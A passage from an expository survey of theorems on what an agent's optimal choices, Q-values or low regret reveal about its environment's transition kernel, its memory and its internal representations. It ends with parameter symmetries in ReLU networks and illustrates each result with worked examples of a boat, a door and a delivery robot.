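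The same cancellation happens for every reward that depends on the bay and the action. The kernels still make different predictions. If the pilot always steers, the boat spends 66% of its time in the north under *P* and 70% under *P′*.

Batra's theorem describes all such pairs of kernels. Let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the row of probabilities for the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and let γ be the discount factor. Then *P* and *P′* have the same optimal actions for every state-action reward exactly when there is one invertible matrix *L*, each of whose rows adds up to 1, such that

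*P′*(*s*, *a*) = [*P*(*s*, *a*) + (1/γ) × (row *s* of *L* − *I*)] *L*⁻¹

for every state and action, where *I* is the identity matrix. For the boat, the rows of *L* are (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The formula turns a chance *p* of reaching the north into (*p* − 0.075)/0.9 if the boat starts in the north and (*p* + 0.05)/0.9 if it starts in the south. This gives (0.30 − 0.075)/0.9 = 0.25 for drifting from the north and (0.40 + 0.05)/0.9 = 0.50 for drifting from the south, as in the table. The other two entries work out in the same way.

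The proof uses rewards that make all actions equally good. Pick any list of numbers *v*, one for each state. For each action in state *s*, set the reward to *v*(*s*) minus γ times the expected value of *v* in the next state under *P*. Then under *P* every action is optimal, and each state's value is its number in *v*. If *P′* always has the same optimal actions, every action must be optimal under *P′* as well, though the states may have different values *w*. Since every policy is now optimal, each policy π must satisfy

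(*I* − γ*P′*^π) *w* = (*I* − γ*P*^π) *v*,

where *P*^π is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π. Solving this for one policy gives *w* = *Lv* for some matrix *L*. Because *v* could be any list of numbers, the same *L* must then satisfy the equation for every other policy. Writing the equation out for one state and action at a time gives the formula. In the other direction, substituting the formula into the agent's decision problem shows that *P* and *P′* agree on how much better one action is than another, so they must agree on which is best.

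With *n* states and *m* actions, a kernel has *mn* rows. Each row must add up to 1, so it has *n* − 1 free entries, and the whole kernel has *mn*(*n* − 1). The matrix *L* has *n*² entries and *n* constraints, so if all the transition probabilities are above zero, the kernel can change in *n*(*n* − 1) independent directions without affecting any optimal action. For the boat, two of the four dimensions are hidden in this way. In a world with ten states and four actions, 90 of 360 are. The hidden share is always 1/*m*, though Batra cautions that this describes the geometry and isn't a fraction of the information about the kernel.

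The choices do fix how the effects of different actions compare. For the boat, steering has 4/3 as much effect in the north as in the south under both kernels (0.36 to 0.27, and 0.40 to 0.30). This ratio is invariant, much as ratios of utility differences were for von Neumann and Morgenstern's agents. With more states, the choices fix the differences between the rows for two actions up to a linear change, given by *L*, that is the same for all of them.

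The equivalence also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.5 and a steering penalty of 0.175, a pilot should steer from the north under *P′* but not under *P*. An observer who could change the pilot's discount factor could therefore tell the two kernels apart.

Batra's observer knows the optimal actions for all state-action rewards, although knowing them for the rewards with a single best action in every state would be enough. Real data cover a few tasks and show one action at a time, which is often slightly suboptimal. It is still unknown how much a well-chosen finite set of rewards would reveal about the kernel, or how far approximately optimal actions would narrow it down.

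### What the rewards can depend on

If rewards depend only on the state, choices reveal less. Suppose steering carries no penalty and the pilot's reward depends only on which bay the boat is in. If the north has the higher reward, the pilot should always steer, and if the south does, the pilot should always drift. This holds for any kernel in which steering makes the north more likely from both bays. The pilot would act the same whether steering raised the chance of being in the north from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 99%. Batra gives a finite test for whether two kernels have the same optimal policies under every state-only reward. The test compares the sets of rewards that make each policy optimal. Batra does not have a formula that generates all the equivalent kernels.

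An agent's choices reveal much more when rewards also depend on the next state, because an action can then be rewarded according to where it leads. Suppose drifting from the south gives a reward of 0.55 if the boat reaches the north and −0.45 if it doesn't, and all other rewards are zero. The average reward for drifting from the south is then −0.05 under *P*, where the chance of reaching the north is 0.40, and 0.05 under *P′*, where the chance is 0.50. A pilot in the south should therefore steer under *P* and drift under *P′*.

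Batra proves that the optimal actions for all rewards of this kind determine every row of the kernel at any state with at least two actions. The row for a state with only one action can remain undetermined, but only if rewarding visits to that state never makes one action better than another. For example, if an environment has two states, and the first has two actions with identical effects while the second has only one action, the agent's choices don't determine what happens in the second state.

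| Rewards depend on | Kernels that can't be told apart from *P* in the boat example |
|---|---|
| state | all those in which steering makes the north more likely from both bays |
| state and action | a two-dimensional family that includes *P′* |
| state, action and next state | none |

Richens and colleagues can recover a transition kernel from an agent's choices, which isn't possible with state-action rewards, because their goals count how often an action leads to a particular state. These goals therefore work like bets on transitions. Anyone who claims that good performance reveals an agent's environment needs to specify what the agent was rewarded for.

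### Reading the agent's values

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Someone who can read an agent's Q-values learns more about the environment than someone who sees only which action has the highest Q-value.

Suppose a pilot in a world with kernel *P* always steers and gets a reward of 1 on each arrival in the north. Counting this reward, being in the north next is worth 3.65 and being in the south next is worth 2.66. The Q-value of drifting from the south is 3.06, which is 40% of the way from 2.66 to 3.65, so drifting must lead north with probability 0.40. Here the values for a single reward determine this probability, which the optimal actions for all state-action rewards did not.

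With more states, Q-values for one reward may not be enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the agent wants to reach a goal. Its values show how far each position is from the goal, but if two positions are equally far away, the values don't show which of them an action leads to. More generally, different kernels can produce the same values, so a model that gets the values right may still get the transitions wrong. This problem is called value equivalence, after a principle that Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020.

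The way out is to use several goals. For a given state, action and goal, the Bellman equation says that the Q-value equals the average worth of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Each goal therefore supplies one linear equation for the same unknown probabilities. Letcher and colleagues worked out how many goals make the solution unique if the Q-values are exact:

| Environment with finitely many states | Goals that are enough, for almost all rewards |
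|---|---|
| Each action has one certain result | 1 |
| Each action has at most *N* possible results, which the observer knows | *N* − 1 |
| Each action has at most *N* possible results, which the observer doesn't know | 2*N* − 1 |
| Any action may lead to any state | as many as there are states |

They also prove that varying the policy and discount factor can't always replace varying the goal. In some environments with four or more states, the Q-values for a single goal don't determine the kernel, even if they are known for every policy at every discount factor.

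P-learning extracts the kernel by starting from a guess and adjusting it until it fits the agent's Q-values as closely as possible. If there are too few goals, many kernels fit equally well, and the simplest version of the method returns the one closest to the starting guess. Part of the recovered model then comes from the researcher's guess.

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on FourRooms, a small maze. A single goal was enough to recover the environment almost perfectly when moves always succeeded. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and twenty were enough when the agent could be teleported.

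Letcher and colleagues also tried Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints and a continuous range of positions and speeds. Their theory requires infinitely many goals for this kind of environment, but they trained the agent on four fingertip positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, whereas the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely in the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal in the original simulation, even at reaching a target speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

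Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, one on positions and the other on speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models shared most of their errors, so some of the similarity may come from the extraction method, which was the same for both. The experiments also don't cover agents that have no Q-values or that see only part of their environment.

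### One policy for one reward

So far the observer has seen the agent pursue many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much an observer can learn about the environment from a single policy that is optimal for a single reward. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and non-constant rewards that depend only on the state. The observer initially regards all transition kernels as equally likely.

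Knowing an agent's optimal policy gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. There are *m*ⁿ possible policies. Almost every kernel has a single optimal policy, and each policy is optimal for the same share of kernels. The shares are equal because, for any two policies, we can swap the effects of the two actions they choose in every state where they differ. This turns each kernel for which the first policy is optimal into one for which the second is, without changing the volume of the set. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the space of possible kernels to 1/*m*ⁿ of its size.

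For the boat this comes to 2 bits. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, it comes to 46 bits about a kernel with 1,900 free numbers. The figure doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent looks, provided that the agent could start in any state or looks at least two steps ahead.

Writing the policy down also takes *n* log₂ *m* bits, so the theorem shows that every bit of the policy carries information about the world to an observer who knows nothing. An observer who already knows something may learn less. Anyone who knows that steering makes the north more likely, and that the pilot's reward depends only on being in the north, can predict that the pilot will always steer, and learns nothing from seeing it happen. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but this observer's prior changes, so the extension doesn't cover it.

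### Agents that know their world in patches

The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that even a mediocre agent reveals an accurate kernel if its goals are deep enough. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent often can't maintain even mediocre performance as its goals get deeper. The result applies to any agent that isn't optimal, doesn't randomise, and chooses actions using only its goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, there is some depth at which such an agent does worse than that rate allows on at least one goal. The agent may therefore satisfy the theorem's condition up to a certain depth, but not at every depth.

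Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. For the door, they would have the robot choose between betting that it opens exactly *r* times in ten pushes and betting that it opens exactly *r* + 1 times. An optimal robot prefers the smaller number if the probability of opening is below (*r* + 1)/11, and the larger number if it is above. Since this robot prefers three openings to both two and four, the probability must be between 3/11 and 4/11, or 0.27 and 0.36. If the agent's failure rate on these particular bets is at most δ, and δ is below 1/2, the error is at most

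1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2δ).

With *n* = 100, δ = 0.02 and *P* = 0.3, this is just under 0.01, compared with 0.066 for the earlier theorem. An agent can pass this test for one transition and still do very badly on others.

The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and certifies a transition only if the agent's choices are compatible with that probability. It therefore suits someone who knows the world and wants to find out which parts an agent has mastered. Someone who wants to learn about an unknown world from the agent would need another way to tell which transitions to trust. Lu and colleagues also report a proof that, outside the certified transitions, any world model built to fit the agent's behaviour must differ from the real dynamics by more than a trivial amount.

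### Recoverable from the policy, stored in the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can train a general agent without the agent learning a world model. Whether that is right depends on what "learning a world model" means. They count an agent as having a model if its policy determines its environment's transition probabilities to within some error. They say this doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows about its environment.

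A robot with a lookup table could pass their test for the door. The table would need eleven entries, one for each *k* from 0 to 10, with "red" in the first three and "blue" in the rest. A researcher can find the point where the entries change and calculate that the door opens about 30% of the time. But no entry contains this figure, and the robot may be unable to work it out. If its next task depended on the chance that the door opens twice in a row, the table would hold enough information for a rough answer, but such a robot couldn't use it. As with the lookup tree for even numbers, ruling out this kind of robot requires a further assumption, such as a limit on memory.

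P-learning has the same limitation. In the Reacher experiment, the information about how the arm moves came from the agent's Q-values, but a separate program extracted the model and planned with it. Letcher and colleagues say that their agents "contain hidden generalisation capabilities". The experiment shows that someone can build a more general agent from what the original one learned, but not that the original agent could reach a target speed by itself.

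An agent can also store a model that its choices don't reveal. Suppose a pilot plans using the kernel *P′* in a world that follows *P*. Every probability in its complete, explicit model is wrong, yet it still chooses optimally for every state-action reward. From those choices, an observer could recover only the family that contains both kernels. The observer could find out which kernel the pilot uses by inspecting its internals, or by offering it a reward that depends on where the boat goes next.

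Poor planning can also hide an agent's model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might know its environment well but plan too badly to meet their standard of competence. Their procedure could then miss the model, while examining the agent's internal activations might reveal it.

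## What must a competent agent remember, and in what form?

An agent that sees the full state of its environment can often act well without memory, but one that sees only part of it has to retain information about the past. A theorem about what such an agent must remember is therefore also a theorem about its internal states. The classic example, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, concerns machines that read symbols and give yes-or-no answers.

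### The smallest machine for a task

Suppose a machine reads a binary number digit by digit and reports after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by 3. Two strings of digits are equivalent if the right answer is the same for both, now and after any digits added to both. Reading a digit *d* turns the number *a* into 2*a* + *d*, so strings that leave the same remainder on division by 3 are equivalent. Strings with remainder 0 are not equivalent to the others, because only remainder 0 calls for "yes". Strings with remainders 1 and 2 are not equivalent to each other, because adding the digit 1 gives different answers: 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 is divisible by 3 and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 is not. The task therefore has three equivalence classes.

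According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite machine can perform a task of this kind exactly when the task has finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class and is unique up to isomorphism.

The proof generalises the argument about the even-number machines. If two strings lead a correct machine to the same state, it will give the same answers after both, whatever input follows, so the strings belong to the same class. Ignoring states that no string reaches, mapping each state to its class gives a homomorphism from the machine onto the smallest one. A machine with three states must have exactly one for each class, so its map is reversible.

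Every machine that behaves correctly thus needs a minimum amount of memory, which for some tasks is infinite. If the task is to report whether a string contains equally many 0s and 1s, the machine must be in different states after five 1s and after six 1s, because adding five 0s balances only the first string. The same is true for any two different numbers of 1s, so no finite machine can do the task.

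### From right answers to probabilities

Many environments are too noisy for answers to be certain. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, extend the idea to prediction. They treat two histories as equivalent if both lead to the same probabilities for every possible future, and call the resulting classes causal states.

For example, a lamp might flash red or green once a second. After a green flash either colour is equally likely, but after a red flash the next is always green. The lamp has two causal states, "last flash red" and "last flash green". Someone who remembers the last two flashes predicts no better but distinguishes three cases, because they treat red-then-green and green-then-green as different even though both lead to the same predictions.

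*What Is a Macrostate?* gives the general result that any set of states that predicts as well as possible must subdivide the causal states, apart from histories with probability zero. This parallels the homomorphism onto the smallest machine. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* measures the size of a memory by the entropy of its states. In the long run a third of the lamp's flashes are red, so its causal states have an entropy of 0.92 bits. The three two-flash memories are equally likely and have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Among all the sets of states that predict optimally, only the causal states have the least entropy.

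Some simple processes have infinitely many causal states. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2), and each pair of counts gives different predictions about future tosses. A perfect predictor can forget the order of the tosses but must remember both counts, however large they grow. An agent with finite memory can only approximate these predictions.

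An agent that acts also needs to predict what would follow from each course of action. Nayebi defines a test as a sequence of actions together with a set of observations that might follow, such as "push the door twice and see it open at least once". The predictive state of a history is the list of every test's probability given that history. An agent can calculate this list from a belief state, but the belief state may contain more information. Suppose the hidden state of the environment includes the colour of a wire, and the colour never affects anything the agent observes. Two beliefs that differ only about the colour give the same predictions, so the agent does not need to distinguish them to predict the result of any test.

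The classes also depend on which observers do the testing. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, considers observers with limited numbers of internal states and steps. Two histories are equivalent for a family of such observers if each observer in the family would see the same probabilities of future observations after either one. Nixon proves that these classes again give a smallest model of the environment, unique up to isomorphism. Any other model that looks the same to the whole family maps onto it.

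Restricting the family can merge classes but never split them. In one of Nixon's examples, an observer with a single internal state can't tell two histories apart by repeating either of its two actions. An observer that chooses between the actions by coin toss at each step will, a quarter of the time, get an observation that identifies the history. An agent might therefore satisfy every weak evaluator while merging histories that a slightly stronger one would separate.

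### The cost of merging two histories

The theorems above assume perfect answers or perfect predictions. Nayebi's results under partial observation allow for mistakes.

A delivery robot takes a lift and stops in front of a closed door. The doors on all floors look alike, so the robot can work out which floor it is on only from its memory of the ride. A push opens the door with probability 0.75 on the second floor and 0.25 on the third. Before pushing, the robot bets on whether the door will open, and it succeeds if the bet is right.

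If the robot's memory doesn't record the floor, it must bet "yes" with the same probability *q* on both floors. At these odds, regret is two thirds of the probability of choosing the worse bet, so it is (2/3)(1 − *q*) on the second floor and (2/3)*q* on the third. The average of the two is 1/3 for every *q*, so the robot can't make up for the lost information by randomising.

In general, call two bets opposite and confident if the event has a probability of at least 0.5 + μ after one history and at most 0.5 − μ after the other. An agent that merges the two histories has an average regret of at least *c*/2 on that test, where *c* is again 4μ/(1 + 2μ). Now suppose an evaluator repeatedly draws a test and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. The share of draws in which the agent has merged the pair and the test calls for opposite confident bets is at most

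2 × (average regret)/*c*.

With a margin μ of 0.25, *c* is 2/3. If the average regret is 0.02, these merged pairs carry at most 2 × 0.02/(2/3) = 0.06, or 6%, of the test weight.

How much the bound rules out depends on the choice of tests. If opposite confident bets come up in only 5% of draws, the 6% limit rules out nothing, and the agent may have merged every such pair. An evaluator who wants to learn about an agent's memory must therefore include many pairs whose members look alike now but call for different bets.

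The same arithmetic weakens two further conclusions of Nayebi's. One is that when tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about doors and questions about lights, low regret forces the agent to keep the distinctions that each block needs. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. For a block that makes up a tenth of the tests, however, the 6% limit becomes 60% of the draws within that block. The result also doesn't require separate physical modules, because a single memory could store the distinctions for every block mixed together.

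The other conclusion is that the robot must remember which regime it is in. If doors stick in wet weather, so that the best bet changes from "yes" to "no", its memory must differ between wet days and dry ones. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks. The theorem requires much less than emotion, since one stored bit for "wet" would satisfy it.

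### Why fair bets don't reveal confidence

A robot making fair bets on whether doors will open can treat a door that opens 60% of the time the same as one that opens 95% of the time without doing worse, because "yes" is the better answer for both. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined.

The proof uses an environment like a tape that the agent reads one symbol at a time and cannot alter. With probability *r*, which is greater than one half, the tape contains only 0s, and otherwise it contains only 1s. In every test, the agent bets on whether the symbols it reads will belong to some set of sequences. The best bet is "yes" if the set includes the run of 0s and "no" otherwise. The predictive states are different when *r* is 0.6 and when it is 0.9, but the best bets are the same, so the agent needs to know only that 0s are more likely.

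Bets at many thresholds remove the ambiguity. In each bet, the robot chooses between winning if the door opens and winning a lottery with a known chance. It makes ten such choices, with lottery chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the door opens with probability 0.73, an optimal robot prefers the door to the seven lotteries up to 0.65 and the lottery in the other three cases. It chooses the door in seven of the ten bets, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the door opens.

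With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi bounds the mean squared error of such estimates by

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4*K*²).

For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.02, the bound is 0.0425, or a typical error of about 0.21. Adding lotteries barely lowers the bound, because 0.04 of it comes from the regret. If the regret falls to 0.001, the typical error is about 0.07. With a single lottery at even odds, the bound allows an error of 0.5 even for a perfect agent, as in the fair bet.

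These choices also require the agent to remember more. Suppose an event has different probabilities after two histories, and a lottery's chance of winning lies between them. An optimal agent then chooses the event after one history and the lottery after the other, so its memory must distinguish the two histories. The two ticket prices in Wentworth's flood example had the same effect. With enough lotteries with different chances, an optimal agent's memory must preserve every distinction in the predictive state, at least for the tests it is offered.

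Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule by which predictive states change, if the change is linear and a finite list of tests captures everything relevant. He expects these conditions to hold in practice for restricted tasks that an evaluator can reset, and recommends the test-by-test method for more open-ended settings.

### When two agents' memories match

Nayebi's convergence result compares the memories of two agents that face the same fair bets. For each history, each test gets the label "yes" if its probability is at least 0.5 + μ, "no" if it is at most 0.5 − μ, and "unclear" otherwise. A history's profile is the full list of its labels.

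The theorem assumes that both agents' average regret approaches zero on the same distribution of tests and pairs of histories. It also assumes that both agents are minimal, meaning that histories with the same profile share a memory state. Finally, it assumes that whenever two histories have different profiles, tests that call for opposite confident bets have positive weight. Under these conditions, the two memories agree up to an invertible recoding, so each agent's memory state is a function of the other's for almost all the histories that the evaluation covers.

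This is because each agent's memory must group histories exactly by profile. Vanishing regret and the condition on tests prevent an agent from merging histories with different profiles, and minimality prevents it from separating histories with the same profile.

The conclusion can fail without the condition on tests. Suppose the doors on three floors open with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the only test is a single push. The three floors have different profiles, but no test calls for opposite confident bets about the first and second doors. One robot could use the same memory state for the 0.5 and 0.8 doors, and another could use the same state for the 0.5 and 0.2 doors. Both would bet perfectly with two memory states, but neither robot's memory would determine the other's.

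Minimality is a strange thing to expect of a capable agent, because an agent with an accurate and detailed model of a building would violate it. For example, a robot that remembers that one door opens 80% of the time and another 95% isn't minimal for fair bets, because both doors have the label "yes". If the agents aren't minimal, each memory still maps onto the profiles, but one robot may also remember the colour of the lift while the other remembers what time it arrived. If the agents face different tests, their memories may not even have the profiles in common.

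These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two copies of the same wasteful agent have matching memories without meeting them. But they show how much we must establish before predicting a match from good performance.

### Are trained networks minimal?

Ordinary training scores a network's outputs and doesn't directly penalise extra distinctions in its activations. Any merging of redundant states has to come from the way training proceeds, and may stop before all of them have merged. Even the network that van Rossem and Saxe trained successfully on the even-number task kept more states than it needed.

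The answer also depends on the rule for telling states apart. Activations vary continuously, so almost every network counts as wasteful under a strict rule, while a loose rule may merge states that lead to different outputs later.

A researcher can more easily show that a memory isn't minimal than that it is. If the researcher can read the colour of the lift from the robot's activations, and the colour never matters for the tests, the memory contains an unnecessary distinction. Failing to find the colour is weaker evidence, because the memory may store it in a form that the method can't read.

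### The same information in a tangled form

Researchers usually look for information in a network by training a small model, called a probe, to read some quantity from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and, for a yes-or-no question, checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two robots record which of four doors they are facing, using two switches that can each be 0 or 1:

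| Chance that the door opens | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 00 | 00 |
| 30% | 01 | 11 |
| 70% | 10 | 01 |
| 90% | 11 | 10 |

Each code is an invertible recoding of the other, so the robots remember the same thing. In code A, the left switch shows whether the door is more likely than not to open, and a linear probe can read it. In code B, the door is more likely than not to open when the two switches differ, which no linear probe can detect. The probe's weighted totals for 01 and 10 would both have to exceed its threshold, and those for 00 and 11 would both have to fall short. That is impossible because each pair of settings uses each switch's weight once, so the two pairs have the same combined total.

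Such codes aren't rare. The linear probe fails on eight of the 24 ways to assign four doors to the four settings. With eight doors and three switches, it fails on 80% of the assignments if half the doors are likely to open. Training doesn't pick codes at random, so these figures don't predict how often the probe would fail on real networks, but they show that an invertible recoding gives little assurance that a linear probe will work. A more flexible probe could read code B, but a probe that is flexible enough can fit almost any labelling of the states, which brings back the problem of observers who are free to choose their mapping.

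A theorem has to narrow the class of allowed recodings before it can say anything about form:

| Two memories may differ by | What they must still have in common |
|---|---|
| any invertible recoding | which histories share a state |
| an invertible linear map | also which quantities a linear probe can read |
| a rotation or reflection | also the distances and angles between states |

### Assumptions that yield linear maps

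Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a large family of models determines its representations up to a linear map. A model in this family turns an input *x*, such as a passage of text, into a list of *M* numbers *f*(*x*). It also has a list *g*(*y*) for every possible output *y*, such as each word that might come next. The probability of *y* is proportional to

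exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Language models such as GPT-2 compute their final probabilities in this way.

Suppose a second model, with lists *f′* and *g′*, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input and output. Choose a reference output *y*₀. In the first model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of *y* and *y*₀ is *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)), and the second model must give the same number. Each choice of *y* supplies one linear equation connecting *f*(*x*) with *f′*(*x*). If there are *M* outputs whose differences from *y*₀ are independent, in the sense that none is a combination of the others, the equations have a unique solution:

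*f*(*x*) = *A* *f′*(*x*),

with one matrix *A* for all inputs. The matrix is invertible if the representations of the inputs are varied enough too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider this easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the numbers in its representation.

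The linear form comes from the premise that the model's output layer reads the representation with dot products. The model therefore can't use a tangled code there without changing its outputs. The theorem covers only this final representation. According to Nielsen and colleagues, nobody has yet established which recodings are possible in earlier layers.

Another limit, which *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, is that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data. If a linear probe can recover the season from one model's final representation, a linear probe can also recover it from the other's, but the theorem doesn't show that this is possible for either model.

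Linear maps can also distort geometry greatly. Stretching one axis by a factor of 10 turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11 degrees apart. Researchers who use the angle between two representations to measure how similar they are for the model are therefore relying on something the model's outputs don't determine.

### Assumptions that yield rotations

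In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) rule out such stretching, but only under much stronger assumptions. They study systems that learn to predict their surroundings from observations such as camera images. An encoder turns each observation into a state, and a predictor estimates the next state from the current state and an action.

Their theorem assumes that the true state has a normal distribution and changes linearly, apart from normally distributed noise. It also assumes that each observation determines the true state. The encoder must produce states with a standard normal distribution, which fixes their scale. If training finds the exact optimum and two further conditions hold, the learned state is the true state up to a rotation or reflection. The predictor then gives the correct average effect of every action, in the learned state's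 coordinates.

One of the two conditions stops nonlinear features from displacing the true variables. It requires that the lowest share of variance the present state and action predict in any part of the next state exceed the square of the highest. Suppose these shares range from 50% to 80%. A nonlinear feature, such as one based on the square of the most predictable variable, can then be 0.8² = 64% predictable, and an encoder might achieve a lower error by storing it in place of the least predictable variable. If the highest share were 60%, nonlinear features could reach only 36%, and storing the true variables would give the lower error.

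The other condition is that actions vary for reasons besides the state. If a driver brakes at every red light, we can't learn from the data what accelerating would have done. Zhang and colleagues find that when actions vary too little in some direction, a model can have a small training error and still be badly wrong about actions that the driver rarely takes.

Unlike Roeder and colleagues, they relate the learned state to the true one. But their theorem concerns a system that training has optimised to predict. An agent selected only for its actions may have no such encoder, so good performance alone is no reason to expect a rotated copy of the world's state.

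### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

Real networks never reach an exact optimum, and two of them rarely give exactly the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the learned state is close to a rotation of the true one if the excess error is small enough. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' outputs does not guarantee that the linear result holds even approximately. This divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

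For example, a confident image classifier given a picture of a truck assigns nearly all the probability to "truck" and divides the tiny remainder among "ship", "horse" and the other labels. The remainder barely affects the divergence, but the equations that determine the representation depend on exactly how the model divides it. Two models can therefore label every truck the same way while one gives more of the remainder to "ship" and the other gives more to "horse".

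Nielsen and colleagues build such pairs by rearranging the clusters of representations so that each label gets different neighbours. They then lengthen the vectors *g*(*y*), which makes both models more certain while leaving the representations of the inputs unchanged. They measure similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map connects two representations:

| Length of the output vectors | Divergence between outputs | Mean canonical correlation |
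|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs become almost identical, while the representations remain about as dissimilar as they can be.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with only two numbers in the final representation. Two training runs ended with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, so their outputs differed even though their losses were similar. The experiment shows that networks with similar losses can organise the same categories differently, but not that training produces the extreme pairs in the table.

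A small gap between outputs does guarantee similar representations if the gap is measured by comparing logarithms of probabilities, so that differences among very unlikely labels count too. The guarantee is informative only if this gap is below 1/(2*M*), where *M* is again the number of entries in the representation. For a representation with 1,000 entries, the limit is 0.0005. The two CIFAR-10 networks had representations with two entries, which gives a limit of 0.25, and the gap between them was about 1.55.

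Training may still make networks more alike than the theorem guarantees. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths to label points in a plane, using twenty random starts for each width, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks had outputs closer to each other by the new measure, and their representations were more alike. But the final representation in these networks had only two numbers, so the trend may not hold for models with thousands.

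## Do networks that behave alike share weights or mechanisms?

On the physical reading, a selection theorem would predict an agent's parts, such as a neural network's weights. No theorem that starts from performance alone can do this, because one can always change some of a network's weights without changing its outputs. Such a change is called a parameter symmetry. Researchers disagree about whether performance fixes a network's mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from its inputs to its outputs, even for networks that only add two numbers.

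### Changing the weights but not the function

Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

This is 0 for inputs below 0, rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input does, and then stays at 1. Four networks that compute this function are:

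| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Activations when *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | unit 1 − unit 2 | 2, 1 |
| Reordered | ReLU(*x* − 1) | ReLU(*x*) | unit 2 − unit 1 | 1, 2 |
| Rescaled | ReLU(10*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 0.1 × unit 1 − unit 2 | 20, 1 |
| Flipped | ReLU(−*x*) | ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 + unit 1 − unit 2 | 0, 0 |

Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the function of any layered network, because the next layer sums their contributions and the order doesn't affect the sum. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* also leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*). *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats weights that differ only in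 these two ways as equivalent, and aims to recover only the equivalence class from the network's function.

The flipped network isn't in the same class as the other three. It relies on the identity ReLU(*z*) = *z* + ReLU(−*z*), which leaves an *x* from the first unit and an *x* − 1 from the second. These differ by a constant, so the output bias can absorb the difference. Even a rough prediction such as "both units are active when the input is 2" is true of the other three networks but false of the flipped one. In all four, one unit switches on or off at 0 and another at 1. Any network with a single layer of ReLU units that computes this function must have units that switch at those points, because its output can bend only where a unit switches.

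Some networks have only the obvious symmetries. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network has one hidden layer of tanh units (whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve) and none is redundant, the only way to change its weights without changing its function is to reorder units or flip their signs. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed that some deep ReLU networks have no symmetries besides reordering and rescaling, at least if the layers never get wider towards the output. But the same paper shows that randomly chosen weights have some chance of giving a network further symmetries. For example, if a second-layer unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never switches on, because the first layer's outputs are never negative. Those weights can take any other negative values without affecting the network's output.

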